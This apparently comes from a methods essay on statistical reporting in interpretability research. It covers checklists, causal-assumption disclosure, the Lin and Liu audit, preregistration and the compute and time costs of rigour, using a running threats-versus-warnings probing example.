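NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they don't include its checklist. Under the item on statistical significance, authors can answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should explain which source of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of compute error bars would take.

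The researcher could satisfy this item with the interval from 0.67 to 0.85 around her AUC, even if she had picked the highest of 6,080 scores, because the item doesn't cover how many results she chose from. Other items come closer to covering this, including one on how authors chose their hyperparameters and one on whether the project used more computation than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. But scoring 6,080 combinations of pair and layer from saved activations takes so little computation that reporting the total would hardly reveal the search.

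The older *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, is more useful here because it covers results that involve many experiments. Researchers who follow it report the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the method and criterion for choosing among settings, and summary statistics such as the mean and variance. If she applied it to probes, she would have to disclose the 6,080 scores and her choice of the highest.

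*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting steps specifically for interpretability. Authors should:

- define what they want to explain, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error
- report how much error remains in the best explanation
- check whether the evidence supports one explanation or several
- estimate the uncertainty, compare the result with explicit null hypotheses and state the scope of the claim

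For threats and warnings, the allowed explanations are linear directions, and the remaining error is the 24% of comparisons in which the warning projects higher than the threat. When checking whether several explanations fit, she should report that directions fitted on different prompts can differ a lot and still work about equally well. The paper recommends that authors state null hypotheses, uncertainty and scope explicitly, but it doesn't require its formal notation.

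There is still no agreed standard for the field. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls on researchers to develop guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing.

### Causal claims and the ten-paper audit

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask authors who make a causal claim to disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would support that claim. For example, suppose the researcher removes her direction from the activations and the model stops responding differently to threats and warnings. To conclude that the model was using the direction to tell them apart, she has to assume that removing it didn't disrupt something else the model needed. If the model's responses don't change, it may still represent the difference elsewhere.

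Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or an association.
2. If the abstract makes a causal claim, name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
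5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

A separation score alone shows only an association, so the researcher would only have to state that limit in the abstract. The other requirements would apply if she claimed that the model uses the direction.

To show that such disclosure is lacking, Lin and Liu audited ten papers from four areas: circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into simpler features), causal abstraction and probing. They selected the papers deliberately and not at random. One person coded each paper on four questions:

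| Question | Results for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly, none with a stated basis for identification |
| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | 0 yes, 3 only with a sensitivity analysis, 7 no |
| Does it use a validation score as causal support without separately stating the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

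The two papers that kept validation scores and assumptions apart were both about how interpretability methods fail.

The audit shows that several prominent papers don't make these disclosures, but, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, it can't show how common the problem is. Even if the ten papers were a random sample, finding no dedicated section in any of them would be consistent with up to 26% of all papers having one.

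In a follow-up on 30 papers, two coders again found no dedicated sections, but this is weak evidence because they read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. They also agreed on only 57% of the papers when coding the disclosure of assumptions. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used validation scores as causal support, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

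### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a public, time-stamped site before starting a set of experiments. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), researchers then follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departures. In some versions, reviewers also assess the plan before the experiments begin. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes preregistration as a safeguard against selective reporting and against presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come first. It adds that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational research.

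Registering a plan is weaker evidence when the data already exist, as they often do in interpretability research. In a clinical trial, nobody knows the patients' outcomes when the researchers register their plan. An interpretability researcher with an open model and a set of prompts can run the whole analysis in a minute, look at the result and then register a plan that predicts it. The plan's time stamp would not prove that she made the prediction before seeing the result. She can avoid this problem by registering the plan before she writes or collects new prompts for the confirmatory test.

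Deciding everything in advance is also difficult. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) found that participants struggled to turn a general learning problem into a concrete specification. Its protocol therefore has two parts and lets researchers report changes to the first part before they test their model. For threats and warnings, the researcher could first register the hypothesis and how she will collect new prompts. She could then develop the direction on old prompts and register the final direction and layer before scoring the new ones. She could also register a rule for making a choice, such as "use the layer with the highest cross-validated AUC on the old prompts".

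A light form of preregistration is a dated analysis plan saved in a file. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four studies around a language model tuned for longevity, saved its plan in a code repository with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. It also recorded hashes for the analysis scripts, and the analysis stops if a script no longer matches. The paper acknowledges that outsiders can't verify when the plan was fixed because the repository is private. Posting the hash publicly on the same day would let them verify the date without seeing the plan. A site such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, both of which *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends, also provides an independent time stamp.

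Exploratory work rarely has a fixed plan, but a dated log can still help. *Preregistering NLP Research* describes a proposal that researchers doing qualitative studies keep updating their preregistration as the project develops. If a researcher logs every pair, layer and score as she tries it, she can report how many of each she tried.

### The cost of rigour

Some researchers think reporting rules of this kind do more harm than good. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticises the growth of the NeurIPS checklist. The checklist had one line about error bars in 2021 and a long paragraph on how to calculate and describe them by 2024, and it now runs to 3,800 words. Recht argues that recent advances in machine learning came from intuition, not statistics, and that nobody has explained whether the rules improve papers. For a test with only 15 questions, he would rather just look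 at the answers.

Reading the examples is useful in exploratory work too. Reading the ten threats with the lowest projections, for instance, may reveal a confound that no p-value would. But reading prompts can't show whether the highest of 190 AUCs is higher than chance would produce.

Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, asks what else would keep researchers' claims in line with their evidence if they didn't report uncertainty. A commenter on her post replied that error bars create a false impression of rigour because they cover only sampling error, which is often smaller than systematic error. This is a problem for separation scores, since an AUC can have a very narrow interval even when it reflects only prompt length. That is a good reason to report a text-only baseline too, but the interval is still worth reporting.

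In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman calls the NeurIPS checklist a nightmare of red tape and objects to its focus on statistical significance. He finds preregistration valuable for the science but wouldn't require it. Leaving it optional seems right for exploratory interpretability, where a researcher may drop most leads within a day. The case for requiring a plan is stronger when she presents a result as confirmed, because readers can't otherwise tell whether she chose the analysis after seeing the data.

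These checks usually need little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that bootstrapping can reuse saved activations and that several null comparisons need at most one extra run of the model. In the running example, the activations for all 2,000 prompts at 32 layers are about 262 million numbers, or half a gigabyte at two bytes each. Once the researcher has saved them, she can shuffle the labels thousands of times without running the model again.

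Randomised networks take more compute because each network has to process the prompts. With the 20 draws that the paper suggests, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if the real score beats every draw. A score whose exact p-value is 0.01 would fail to beat all 20 draws 18% of the time. Twenty draws are also far too few for a Bonferroni correction over 190 pairs, so the researcher should use more whenever she has the compute.

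The bigger constraint is people's time. Retesting five pairs takes about 1,700 new prompts, and somebody has to check that they are independent and free of obvious confounds. It makes sense to spend that time only on results that other work will rely on. Gathering the facts for an exploratory report takes much less effort if she has kept a log. She can put the interval and the number of pairs she tried beside the AUC, and leave the other 189 scores for the appendix so that readers don't have to sort through too many statistics.
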